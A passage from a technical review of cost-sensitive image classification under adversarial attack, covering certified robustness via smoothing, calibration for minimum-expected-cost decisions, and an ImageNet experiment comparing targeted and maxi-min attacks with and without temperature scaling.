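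They also train networks to increase the radii, using a method called Margin-CS that penalises radii below a chosen threshold and multiplies the penalty by the cost of the error. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a guarantee against every costly error at a limit of 0.5. "Reweighted" methods are existing ones that give the sensitive classes more weight in training.

| Errors that carry a cost | Best ordinary method | Best reweighted method | Margin-CS |
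|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled as dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Cat labelled as bird, deer or dog | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Cat labelled as anything else | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Bird or deer labelled as anything else | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |

In all four cases, most of the improvement comes from reweighting, although Margin-CS adds another 12 percentage points when only one kind of misclassification matters. Overall accuracy hardly changes, but some of the protection comes from a bias towards the sensitive class. Margin-CS reduced the error on clean cat images from 40.1% with an ordinary smoothing method to 11.1%, but raised the share of dogs labelled as cats from 13.6% to 44.3%. The minimum-cost rule makes the same trade-off without retraining the network, by labelling more benign scans as malignant.

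At a limit of 0.25, Margin-CS guaranteed 93.5% of images against one chosen confusion, compared with 92.4% for Zhang and Evans's method. Overall accuracy differed more, at 80.9% for Margin-CS and 61.2% for Zhang and Evans's method. Smoothing also works on full ImageNet. With "street sign" as the sensitive class, the guaranteed share rose from 70% for the best ordinary method to 84%. This is a gain of only about seven images, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. Overall accuracy fell from 57.1% to 53.4%.

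Xin and colleagues' test on skin lesions is the closest to the tumour example. They used HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 photographs, and made a missed malignancy ten times as costly as a false alarm. (Their description lists dermatofibroma, a benign growth, twice and calls it malignant. The larger of the two entries, with 1,113 images, is presumably melanoma.)

Compared with the best ordinary method, Margin-CS raised the share of sensitive images with guaranteed robustness from 21.1% to 34.4% and lowered the robust cost from 1.41 to 1.17. With only two classes, each image can be misclassified in just one way, so the cost-sensitive radius is the same as the ordinary one and all of this gain comes from training. The classifier is still far from usable, since it detected only 41.3% of malignant lesions even with no attacker present.

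The guarantees also cover smaller changes than the limit of 0.5 might suggest. Spread evenly over a 299 × 299 colour image, a total change of 0.5 alters each value by about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel on a small CIFAR-10 image would take a radius of about 1.74, but Xin and colleagues found notable gains only up to about 1.5.

Smoothing nevertheless remains the main option for large networks. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing has so far scaled to larger datasets and models than exact verification, with better certified accuracy. It also suits cost-based decisions because it works with any base classifier. An operator could apply the minimum-cost rule to each noisy copy of the input and take the most common decision. The guarantee would then cover the decisions themselves. Zhang and Evans's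 bounds compare logits, so they apply only to the maximum-probability rule.

An evaluation can also combine attacks with proofs. The evaluation in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) runs AutoAttack on each correctly classified image and attempts a proof only if the attack fails, starting with verifiers that need little compute and moving to stronger ones. It treats all errors alike, but an evaluator could apply the same procedure to each target class in descending order of cost. Suppose that, for the carcinoma scan, a proof rules out "harmless", an attack reaches the other malignant tumour, and neither method settles whether the follow-up class is reachable. The worst-case cost is then 6 if that class is reachable and 2 if it is not.

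## Why decisions by expected cost depend on calibration

### One scan at two temperatures

Temperature scaling can change a decision under the minimum-cost rule, but never under the maximum-probability rule. In the earlier three-class tumour example, confusing the two benign classes costs 1, a false alarm costs 3 and a missed carcinoma costs 10. Suppose the network gives a scan logits of 3 for the first benign class, 0 for the second and 1 for carcinoma.

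| | First benign | Second benign | Carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Expected cost at T = 1 | **1.18** | 1.99 | 2.66 |
| Probability at T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Expected cost at T = 2 | 2.45 | 2.94 | **2.31** |

The first benign class is the most probable at both temperatures. Predicting it also has the lowest expected cost at T = 1, but at T = 2 predicting carcinoma has a lower expected cost. The switch happens at about T = 1.85. As T grows, the output moves towards the centre of the probability simplex, which lies inside the carcinoma cell because that cell is so large. Flattening the probabilities therefore makes this operator more cautious.

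Only data on the true classes can show which decision is better. Suppose that 100 scans with these logits include 63 of the first benign class, 14 of the second and 23 carcinomas, so that T = 2 gives the right probabilities. An operator who leaves T at 1 labels all 100 as the first benign class and expects a total cost of 118. The actual cost is 14 + 10 × 23 = 244. Labelling them all carcinoma would have cost 3 × 77 = 231. The wrong decision adds 13 units of cost, but the operator underestimates the total by 126.

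### What calibration guarantees

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) names two guarantees that rule out these two problems: "no surprises" and "no regrets". Both follow from full calibration, which means that among all inputs with the same list of probabilities q, each class B occurs with frequency q_B. The average realised cost of predicting A for those inputs is then

Σ_B C(A,B) · (frequency of B) = Σ_B C(A,B) q_B = C_A

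so the predicted cost of every prediction equals its average realised cost. The prediction that looks cheapest is the cheapest on average. This holds for any cost matrix, which means that a developer can calibrate a network without knowing what its users' errors will cost.

The guarantees compare the minimum-cost rule only with other rules that use the network's output. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) point out that a calibrated network may be completely uninformative, so that its operator makes the same decision for every input. Suppose a network gives a malignancy probability of 0.15 to a group of scans, half of which have a true probability of 0.30 and half of 0. The network is calibrated on this group. With the two-class costs of 10 and 1, the operator calls all of the scans malignant, at an average cost of 0.85. Someone who could tell the halves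 apart would call only the first half malignant, at an average cost of 0.35. Adjusting the network's probabilities cannot close this gap, because both halves have the same output.

Miscalibration does not always cost anything either. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the exact loss for two classes. Let p be the stated probability of malignancy, c the share of scans with that output that are malignant, and p* the decision threshold. If p and c are on the same side of p*, the loss is zero. Otherwise it is

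[C(1,2) + C(2,1)] · |c − p*|

per scan. With the threshold at 1/11, a network that says 0.30 when the truth is 0.60 does no harm to the decision. A network that says 0.05 when the truth is 0.15 costs the operator 11 × (0.15 − 0.09) = 0.65 per scan, although the error in the probability is only a third as large. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show that if c never falls as p rises, moving the threshold works as well as correcting the probabilities.

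This suggests focusing calibration on the probabilities near the threshold. McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, tried this on photographs of skin lesions. They assumed that a missed malignancy always costs more than a false alarm, which puts the threshold below 0.5, and fitted the temperature using only held-out images with a malignancy probability below 0.5. For one network, the calibration error in that range was 2.6% before scaling, 0.8% after ordinary temperature scaling and 0.6% with their method. Above 0.5 their method did worse than ordinary scaling (2.9% against 1.4%), but the operator would treat those lesions as malignant anyway. The gain over ordinary scaling is small, and they did not measure whether their method reduced the cost of decisions.

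### Why calibrating the top class is not enough

With more than two classes, a network can have an ECE of zero and still lead its operator to a costly decision. Suppose it outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for two benign classes and carcinoma, on a group of scans whose true class frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). ECE only compares the top class's probability with its frequency, and here both are 0.6. The operator predicts the first benign class and expects a cost of 1.3 per scan. The actual cost is 0.1 + 3 = 3.1, while predicting carcinoma would have cost 2.1.

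In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) identify the operators who can rely on top-class calibration as those who either name a class or decline to answer, with a cost of 1 for any wrong class and a fixed cost for declining. Class-wise calibration, which checks the probability of each class separately, serves operators who ask about one class at a time. Neither type of calibration covers a general cost matrix, a drawback that *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) also lists.

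Full calibration would be enough, but it is hard to check. Even if we round every probability to the nearest tenth, a three-class network has 66 possible outputs and a ten-class network has 92,378. We would need enough labelled examples for each output to estimate its class frequencies. Zhao and colleagues say that, in general, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of classes.

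### Decision calibration

Their alternative requires the probabilities to be right only as far as they affect decisions. Take a set of cost matrices, and let d be the minimum-cost rule for any matrix in the set. A network is decision calibrated for the set if

E[ Σ_B C(d(x),B) p(B|x) ] = E[ C(d(x),y) ]

for every such rule d and every cost matrix C in the set with the same available decisions. The left side is the average cost according to the network, which the operator can compute without labels. The right side is the average realised cost.

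When d is the operator's own rule, the equation gives "no surprises", meaning that the rule's realised cost equals its predicted cost. It also gives a form of "no regrets". Because C and d may come from different matrices, the predicted and realised costs are also equal for every other rule in the set. The operator's own rule has a predicted cost no higher than that of any other rule in the set, so the operator could not have done better by using one designed for other costs.

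A minimum-cost rule with K possible decisions divides the probability simplex into K cells. Decision calibration for all cost matrices with K decisions means that, for every such division, the average output within each cell matches the class frequencies there. An operator with one fixed tumour matrix needs this for only three cells. For example, among the scans that the rule labels carcinoma, the average predicted probability of carcinoma must equal the fraction that are carcinomas.

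The main theorem of Zhao and colleagues says that the number of samples needed to check or achieve approximate decision calibration grows only polynomially with the number of classes, the number of decisions and the required precision. Their algorithm corrects an existing network's outputs:

1. It searches for the division into K cells with the largest total mismatch between outputs and class frequencies.
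2. In each cell, it adds the average mismatch to every output.
3. It repeats both steps until no division has a mismatch above the tolerance.

The correction does not increase the squared error of the probabilities, apart from sampling error. The worst division is hard to find exactly, so in practice the algorithm uses soft boundaries and gradient descent.

Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on seven kinds of skin lesion, with a network that was about 90% accurate. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the realised cost was generally much higher than the network predicted before the correction, and almost matched the prediction afterwards. Across 500 random cost functions with three possible decisions, about five rounds of correction reduced the gap between predicted and realised cost more than temperature scaling or the more flexible Dirichlet calibration did. The realised cost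 fell only slightly. On ImageNet, the benefit shrank as the number of classes rose to 1,000, and the algorithm became more prone to overfitting. In these tests, the operator mainly gained a better forecast of the cost, as in the example of the 100 scans.

### Later versions of the idea

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that the ordinary minimum-cost rule has the best worst case when the true class frequencies could be anything consistent with the decision-calibration guarantee. This strengthens the case for trusting a decision-calibrated network. The rule's average cost is the same in every case the guarantee permits, because the guarantee fixes the class frequencies in each group of inputs that receive the same decision. In the permitted case where the probabilities are exactly right, no other rule has a lower average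 cost, so no other rule can have a better worst case.

With a weaker guarantee, the best worst-case rule is more cautious. For example, if an operator has calibrated only the average within each bin of outputs, the rule treats every input in a bin as if it had the bin's average probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule on bike-rental forecasts, using a weak guarantee that follows from training on squared error. On ordinary test data, its average utility was 0.463, compared with 0.474 for a rule that treated the forecasts as correct. Under the distribution that was worst for the second rule, among those consistent with the guarantee, the cautious rule averaged 0.412 and the second rule 0.393.

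Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, instead measure the error by comparing predicted and realised utility under the user's own utility function. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, show that errors in different parts of a class hierarchy can cancel in such a comparison. Suppose the network outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but the true frequencies are (0.78, 0.10, 0.12). The predicted and realised costs of predicting the first benign class are both 1.3, so the comparison shows no error. Yet the network understates the risk of carcinoma, which adds 0.19 to the realised cost, and overstates the second benign class, which removes 0.19.

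Their method checks each branch point of the hierarchy separately and corrects only the faulty ones. It reduced the branch-level error on hospital records and on photographs of 30 species. It applies only to utilities chosen in advance. Futami and colleagues also caution that a decision can be suboptimal even when predicted and realised utility match.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for two classes, the harm from miscalibration is hard to measure from a sample. If every output in the sample is different, a separate decision can be chosen in hindsight to suit each outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated network seems to cause large regret, however big the sample. The paper proposes that the operator round the probabilities before acting on them. It then gives an error measure that bounds the operator's regret and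 can be estimated from a moderate sample.

All this work on cost matrices assumes that expected cost is linear in the probabilities. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) explores decision calibration without that assumption.

### Evidence from ordinary images

Experiments on unaltered photographs suggest that calibration often matters less in practice than it could in theory, because networks are usually confident. In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) applied the minimum-cost rule to networks that classify ImageNet and iNaturalist photographs, using distance in a class tree as the cost. The rule only marginally reduced the top prediction's average distance from the true class, but it considerably improved the ranking of the alternatives.

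They prove that no tree can change the decision if the top class has a probability above 0.5. Suppose the top class i has probability p_i, and j is any other class at distance h from it. Switching to j adds a cost of h when i is correct and saves at most h otherwise, so the expected cost rises by at least (2p_i − 1)h, which is positive. The proof requires symmetric costs. In the tumour example, the first benign class had a probability of 0.63 at T = 2, but the decision was still carcinoma because a missed carcinoma costs more than three times as much as a false alarm. With that cost matrix, a benign class is certain to have the lowest expected cost only if its probability is above 10/13, or about 0.77.

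Karthik and colleagues also measured the ECE of networks that other researchers had designed to make milder mistakes. The table shows the most hierarchy-oriented version of each of two such methods.

| Training method | ImageNet subset: before scaling | After | iNaturalist: before scaling | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy | 6.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
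| Soft labels | 57.2% | 11.1% | 19.3% | 11.5% |

Building the costs into training made the probabilities less calibrated, and temperature scaling only partly corrected this. An operator who wants to apply a cost matrix later would do better to start with the network trained without them.

Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025), in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, let the classifier answer with a broader category, such as "hunting dog" for a golden retriever. Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost beat common shortcuts by 1% to 5% on most measures. The advantage grew when they blurred the photographs, because the outputs moved towards the centre of the simplex, where decision rules disagree more often. The maxi-min attack also pushes outputs towards the interior, so the exact probabilities matter for a larger share of inputs.

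Hartnett and colleagues used far less symmetric costs on ImageNet. They treated 100 of the 1,000 classes as sensitive and set the cost of missing one at 200, compared with 5 for a false alarm and 1 or 2 for other errors. On clean images, switching from the maximum-probability rule to the minimum-cost rule lowered the average cost from 6.47 to 2.38, but also lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 61.2%. They then fitted a temperature of 1.124, which reduced ECE from 5.5% to 1.6% on the images used for fitting. Accuracy under the minimum-cost rule fell again, to 57.5%, while the average cost changed to 2.35, a difference well within the margin of error.

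This small change in temperature must have altered more than a thousand labels while barely changing the average cost. One likely reason is that the rule predicts a sensitive class once the sensitive classes have a combined probability of around 2%. Hartnett and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the best ECE, but ECE does not measure whether that combined probability is accurate.

### Why calibration on clean data does not cover attacked inputs

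Calibration's guarantees are averages over some distribution of inputs. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) states that decisions based on calibrated probabilities are the best available only if we judge calibration and cost on the same distribution. An attacker changes the distribution by choosing which inputs receive which outputs.

Suppose a missed malignancy costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. A calibrated network gives a malignancy probability of 0.05 to 1,000 clean scans, of which 50 are malignant. The operator calls them all benign, at an expected cost of 0.5 per scan and a realised total of 500. An attacker then alters 100 other malignant scans until they also get 0.05, so the group now has 1,100 scans, of which 150 are malignant. The expected total cost from the network's probabilities is 550, but the realised cost is 1,500. Calling them all malignant would have cost 950.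 Choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost gives the worse result once the attacker has added more than 45 scans, even though the network's outputs for clean scans are unchanged.

Attacks can distort the predicted cost in either direction. If a targeted attack makes the network almost certain that a carcinoma is benign, the predicted cost is near 0 but the realised cost is 10. The maxi-min attack can raise the predicted cost for an ordinary benign scan to 2.4, even if the operator then labels the scan correctly and the realised cost is 0.

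Temperature scaling cannot separate the altered scans from clean ones with the same logits, because it gives both the same probabilities. The operator could refit the probabilities on a mixture of clean and attacked scans, so that an output of 0.05 becomes 0.14 and leads to a malignant label. That would work only if the attacker never adapts, since an attacker who notices the change can push the next scans to a lower output. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) also notes that temperature scaling works well only when the training and test data meet certain conditions, and tries a variant intended for data from several sources.

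The cautious rules of Kiyani and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they protect only against distributions that satisfy the calibration guarantee, and an attack breaks that guarantee. Without any guarantee, their approach doesn't use the network's output and picks the prediction with the lowest maximum cost. For the three-class tumour matrix, it labels every scan as carcinoma.

### The defender's temperature and the attacker's

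Calibration improves a defender's cost estimates on clean scans, but under attack its main effect is to move the decision boundary. With two classes and a cost ratio of 10 to 1, raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 doubles the logit lead that an attacker needs to pass a malignant scan off as benign, from 2.3 to 4.6. The higher temperature also makes false alarms easier to cause. The defender could get the same decisions by keeping T at 1 and setting the cost ratio to 100 to 1. Any extra protection against missed cancers therefore comes from greater caution and does not require accurate probabilities. If the network is underconfident, calibration lowers T below 1 and reduces that protection.

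The three-class example shows how little the extra caution may help against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose the scan with logits (3, 0, 1) actually shows a carcinoma, and someone has altered the scan. The operator misses the carcinoma at T = 1 but catches it at T = 2. If the attacker can raise the first benign logit from 3 to just above 3.15 while holding the other two fixed, the operator misses it at T = 2 as well.

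An attacker who calibrates a copy of the network changes the attack itself, because the maxi-min gradient depends on the probabilities. For the same logits, its weights are

| Temperature of the copy | First benign | Second benign | Carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | −1.00 | −0.01 | +1.01 |
| T = 2 | +0.44 | +0.10 | −0.53 |

up to a factor of 1/T, which does not affect the sign that PGD uses. At T = 1 the copy predicts a benign class, so the attack raises the carcinoma score. At T = 2 the copy predicts carcinoma, so the attack lowers that score. If the scan really is a carcinoma and the defender uses T = 1, the uncalibrated attack may undo an error that already costs the defender 10, while the calibrated one pushes the scan further into the benign cell. If the scan is benign, raising the carcinoma score is the more harmful direction.

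The attacker does not particularly need accurate probabilities. To predict the defender's decision, the attacker needs the defender's temperature, even if it is a poor one. To find a harmful input, the attacker can use any temperature that helps the search. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), for example, runs attacks on a rescaled copy of a text classifier and then gives the resulting inputs to the original. One version chooses the temperature by calibration, and another by how well an attack works with it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether calibrating the copy raises the defender's realised cost. Hartnett and colleagues tested this with each side calibrating alone and with both calibrating.

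## The ImageNet test of both kinds of attack, with and without calibration

In 2019, Hartnett and colleagues ran targeted attacks and the maxi-min attack on the same ImageNet photographs and compared the realised costs. They then repeated the test with temperature scaling on the attacker's side, the defender's side, and both. The maxi-min attack caused fewer errors than the targeted attacks but cost the defender more. Calibration protected the defender against the maxi-min attack but made the targeted attacks slightly more costly.

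### Networks, costs and attacks

Hartnett and colleagues reasoned that an organisation with a safety-critical classifier would probably know about adversarial examples and choose a network with some resistance to them. So they used three networks that Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) had released with *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*: a ResNeXt-101 and two versions of ResNet-152. The ResNeXt-101 and one ResNet-152 have extra layers that filter noise out of their internal features. Xie and colleagues trained all three entirely on attacked images, using 30 steps of PGD towards a random target class with ε = 16. Hartnett and colleagues made every attack on the ResNeXt-101, which was also their main test network.

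They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into 900 "insensitive" and 100 "sensitive" ones and set these costs for a wrong label:

| | Truly insensitive | Truly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a wrong insensitive class | 1 | 200 |
| Predict a wrong sensitive class | 5 | 2 |

The values are largely arbitrary. Hartnett and colleagues wanted the minimum-cost rule to change many decisions without labelling everything as sensitive.

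The ImageNet test compared three attacks. The first maximised the probability of a random wrong class. The second maximised the probability of a class with the highest cost, which is any insensitive class for a sensitive image and any sensitive class for an insensitive one. The third, the maxi-min attack, raised the lowest expected cost available to the defender.

Each attack started from a random point in the perturbation set and took ten PGD steps of 1.6 brightness levels. Ten steps can move a pixel at most 16 levels, but each pixel's permitted range is 32 levels wide. Even if every step went in the same direction, only about half the pixels could reach the end of their range.

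### Results after ten steps

The table gives accuracy and average realised cost over the 50,000 validation images.

| Attack | Accuracy, maximum-probability rule | Cost | Accuracy, minimum-cost rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random targets | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costliest targets | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

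The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.4 percentage points for accuracy. For cost, they are ±0.30 to ±0.44 under the maximum-probability rule and ±0.08 to ±0.16 under the minimum-cost rule.

Under the maximum-probability rule, the maxi-min attack more than doubled the cost, while the targeted attacks raised it by about 30%. Under the minimum-cost rule, the maxi-min attack raised the cost by 47% and the targeted attacks raised it by about 25%.

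The choice of decision rule affected the defender's cost more than the choice of attack did. A minimum-cost defender averaged a cost of 3.50 per image under the worst attack in the table, while a maximum-probability defender averaged 6.47 with no attack. With this cost matrix, the maximum-probability defender did worse than a defender who ignored the images and always predicted the same sensitive class. That defender would average 4.70, from a cost of 5 for each of the 90% of images that are insensitive and 2 for nearly all of the rest.

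### Where the extra cost came from

Sensitive images make up a tenth of the validation set, and missing one (labelling it as insensitive) costs 200. Each additional percentage point of sensitive images missed therefore adds 0.2 to the average cost. No other error costs more than 5, so the costs and accuracies in the table give a rough estimate of the share of sensitive images the defender missed. Under the maximum-probability rule, that share is between 25% and 31% on clean images and between 61% and 68% under the maxi-min attack, depending on how many of the other errors cost 5 and how many cost 1.

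The confidence intervals narrow these ranges, because their width depends almost entirely on how many images cost 200. For the maxi-min attack:

1. The interval of ±0.44 is 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of 50,000, so the standard deviation of the cost is about 50.2.
2. The average squared cost is 50.2² + 13.94², or about 2,714.
3. If the defender misses a share m of the sensitive images, they contribute 0.1 × m × 200² = 4,000m to that average. Ignoring the other errors, m is about 0.68.

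By the same calculation, about 30% of sensitive images were missed when the images were clean and 39% under random targets. The maxi-min attack raised this share to roughly two thirds. On insensitive images, it lowered accuracy only from about 68% to 63%, while random targets lowered it to 57%. The maxi-min attack therefore caused fewer errors overall than random targets, but more missed sensitive images.

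The attack's end point explains this pattern. Let S be the total probability of the 100 sensitive classes and U that of the 900 insensitive ones, each divided evenly within its group. The expected costs are then

predict an insensitive class: 0.999U + 200S

predict a sensitive class: 5U + 1.98S

They are equal when S is about 0.02, at an expected cost of 4.94. Each insensitive class then has a probability of about 0.11% and each sensitive class about 0.02%.

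To reach that point, a sensitive image has to lose almost all of its sensitive probability, so a maximum-probability defender mislabels it long before the attack is complete. An insensitive image needs a sensitive probability of only 2%, and its correct class can remain the most probable for much of the attack. Images rarely reach that point in ten steps, but the attack pushes them in these directions from the start.

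### Why the costliest targets did no better than random ones

Hartnett and colleagues were surprised that targeting the highest-cost class raised the cost so little. This is partly because 900 of the 999 wrong classes for a sensitive image are insensitive, so a random target already has the highest cost about 90% of the time. The choice of target matters more for insensitive images, but there it can raise the cost of an error only from 1 to 5.

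The results also suggest that the attacks rarely produced the target label. If they had done so on 10% of the images, choosing the highest-cost targets would have raised the average cost by about 0.5, but under the maximum-probability rule it rose by only 0.01. The targeted attacks lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, but probably by pushing images into the nearest wrong class.

A stronger attack can reach its targets on networks of this kind. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports success rates of 38% and 40% for random targets on the two ResNet-152 networks at ε = 16/255. Its attack maximised the target's logit minus the true class's logit, instead of the target's log-probability.

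### Transfer to the other two networks

Hartnett and colleagues submitted the images they had made on the ResNeXt-101 to the two ResNet-152 networks. The table gives the average realised costs.

| Attack | Denoising ResNet-152, maximum probability | Minimum cost | Plain ResNet-152, maximum probability | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.22 | 2.68 | 7.73 | 2.91 |
| Random targets | 8.80 | 2.98 | 9.47 | 3.24 |
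| Costliest targets | 8.87 | 3.07 | 9.48 | 3.29 |
| Maxi-min | 11.68 | 3.66 | 12.03 | 3.99 |

The attacks rank in the same order as before. When transferred, the maxi-min attack added 4.5 and 4.3 to the clean cost under the maximum-probability rule, compared with 7.5 on the ResNeXt-101. Under the minimum-cost rule, it added 1.0 and 1.1, compared with 1.1 on the ResNeXt-101.

This is an easy test of transfer because the three networks have similar designs, and the same team trained them on the same data against the same attack. Attacks usually transfer best between similar networks, so the maxi-min attack might do much worse on a network with a different architecture or training method.

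### More steps

To see whether ten steps were enough, Hartnett and colleagues attacked 10,000 images for up to 1,000 steps. In many cases, 100 or 200 steps did considerably more damage than ten. With enough steps, attacks on the highest-cost targets also did more damage than attacks on random ones under both rules, which fits the explanation that short attacks rarely reached their target.

Xie and colleagues had found the same weakness in short attacks. With random targets, the plain ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 52.5% after ten attack steps to 39.2% after 2,000. The accuracy of a ResNeXt-101 with denoising layers, which won a defence competition in 2018, fell from 56.0% after ten steps to 40.4% after 100.

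Against a maximum-probability defender, the maxi-min attack remained far more costly than the others. Against a minimum-cost defender, its advantage shrank as the number of steps grew, as expected from the difference between the attacks' end points. A targeted attack that always produced the costliest label would cost an average of 24.5 per image (200 for each sensitive image and 5 for each of the rest), so the targeted attacks had far more room to improve.

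The confidence intervals in this part of the experiment are wide. Hartnett and colleagues say that larger samples would have helped but that they lacked the computing power.

### The four calibration cases

Hartnett and colleagues fitted the temperature of 1.124 on the first 5,000 validation images. This temperature lowers the ECE from 0.055 to 0.016. They used the other 45,000 images to test what happened when the defender, the attacker or both applied it.

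The temperature is close to 1, but it can still change decisions because the minimum-cost rule depends on small probabilities. Suppose an image has a probability of 98.4% for one insensitive class and 1.6% for one sensitive class. The expected costs are 3.2 for the insensitive label and 4.9 for the sensitive one, so the rule chooses the insensitive label. At T = 1.124, the sensitive probability rises to 2.5%, the costs become 5.0 and 4.9, and the rule chooses the sensitive label.

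Xie and colleagues trained the network with label smoothing, which makes such changes more likely. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the true class slightly below 100% and shares the difference among all the classes. At their setting of 0.1, a network that learned its targets perfectly would give the 100 sensitive classes a combined probability of about 1% on every insensitive image. That is around half the level at which the minimum-cost rule predicts a sensitive class.

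The table shows the realised costs under the minimum-cost rule. The last two columns are estimates, calculated as before from the published costs, accuracies and confidence intervals.

| Who calibrates | Attack | Cost | Sensitive images missed | Insensitive images labelled sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Random targets | 2.94 | 2% | 54% |
| Defender | Random targets | 3.21 | 1% | 67% |
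| Attacker | Random targets | 2.95 | 2% | 55% |
| Both | Random targets | 3.22 | 1% | 65% |
| Neither | Maxi-min | 3.50 | 8% | 36% |
| Defender | Maxi-min | 3.38 | 3% | 60% |
| Attacker | Maxi-min | 4.16 | 13% | 30% |
| Both | Maxi-min | 3.39 | 6% | 47% |

Without an attack or calibration, the defender missed about 5% of sensitive images and labelled about 25% of insensitive ones as sensitive. The random-target attack therefore reduced missed sensitive images but increased false alarms. It made the classifier assign a little probability to many classes for many images, and a cautious defender treats such images as sensitive.

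Calibration made the defender even more cautious. Against random targets, the defender already missed few sensitive images, so the extra false alarms outweighed the benefit and the cost rose from 2.94 to 3.21. Against the uncalibrated maxi-min attack, calibration reduced the cost per image from missed sensitive images by about 1.1 and increased the cost from other errors by about 1.0, so the total fell slightly.

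The attacker's temperature changed the cost of the targeted attacks by at most 0.02, but it raised the cost of the maxi-min attack against an uncalibrated defender from 3.50 to 4.16.

This increase probably has less to do with accurate probabilities than with the difference between the two temperatures. At the attack's end point, the attacker's copy of the network gives the sensitive classes a combined probability of 1.98%, exactly at the decision boundary. What the defender's network gives them depends on its own temperature:

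- If only the attacker calibrates, the defender's probabilities are sharper, and the same logits give the sensitive classes 1.6%. The defender predicts an insensitive class, which is the expensive mistake on a sensitive image.
- If only the defender calibrates, the defender's probabilities are flatter and give them 2.4%. The defender predicts a sensitive class, which causes false alarms but few missed images.
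- If the temperatures match, the image is on the boundary for both.

The estimated share of missed images is 13% when only the attacker calibrates, 6% to 8% when the temperatures match, and 3% when only the defender calibrates. An attacker who faces a calibrated defender might therefore do better with a temperature of about 1.26. This would restore the mismatch from the case where only the attacker calibrates, but it would also make the attacker's copy badly calibrated. Hartnett and colleagues tried only temperatures of 1 and 1.124, so their results cannot separate the benefit of calibration from the benefit of a higher temperature than the opponent's.

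### The 24-cell game

Hartnett and colleagues combined all the results into a zero-sum game. The attacker chooses one of six attacks, the defender chooses one of four decision methods, and the attacker gains the average cost that the defender loses. Calibration makes no difference under the maximum-probability rule, so only 18 of the 24 pairings are distinct.

| Defender's rule | Random targets | Random targets, calibrated | Costliest targets | Costliest targets, calibrated | Maxi-min | Maxi-min, calibrated |
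|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, calibrated or not | 8.44 | 8.43 | 8.45 | 8.45 | 13.94 | 13.97 |
| Minimum cost, uncalibrated | 2.94 | 2.95 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Minimum cost, calibrated | 3.21 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.38 | **3.39** |

The bold cell is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. The calibrated maxi-min attack is also a dominant strategy, because it produces the highest cost in every row. The defender has no dominant strategy, since the uncalibrated minimum-cost rule does better against all four targeted attacks. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that both parties should calibrate, at least in this setting.

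The case for calibration is stronger for the defender than for the attacker. Calibration reduces the highest cost the defender can face from 4.16 to 3.39, and the confidence intervals (±0.21 and ±0.14) are far from overlapping. It does not hurt the defender on clean images. But a defender who expected random-target attacks at least three quarters of the time, and calibrated maxi-min attacks otherwise, would do better without calibration.

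Against a calibrated defender, the attacker's two best choices are effectively tied, at 3.39 ± 0.14 and 3.38 ± 0.10. Maxi-min, at 3.39 ± 0.14, has only a small advantage over choosing the costliest targets, at 3.25 ± 0.06.

Checking whether the intervals overlap is a crude test here because every attack used the same photographs. An image that is hard to classify makes every attack harder, and comparing the attacks image by image would remove much of that shared variation. Hartnett and colleagues do not give such a comparison, and some of their averages cover 50,000 images while others cover 45,000.

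The better test might not help much with one important comparison. Against the uncalibrated maxi-min attack, calibration lowered the defender's cost from 3.50 to 3.38, by the estimates above through rescuing about 250 sensitive images. Chance variation in that number alone gives the 0.12 difference a margin of about ±0.14. If calibration actually raised the defender's cost, the equilibrium could require each side to choose at random whether to calibrate.

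The results also appear to contain a copying error. When only the attacker calibrates, the defender's performance on clean images should be the same as when neither side does, with an accuracy of about 61.2% and a cost of 2.38. Hartnett and colleagues instead list 57.5% and 2.35, the figures for a calibrated defender. The neighbouring results for targeted attacks match an uncalibrated defender, so the error seems limited to the clean-image results, which are not used in the game.

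### What the comparison leaves open

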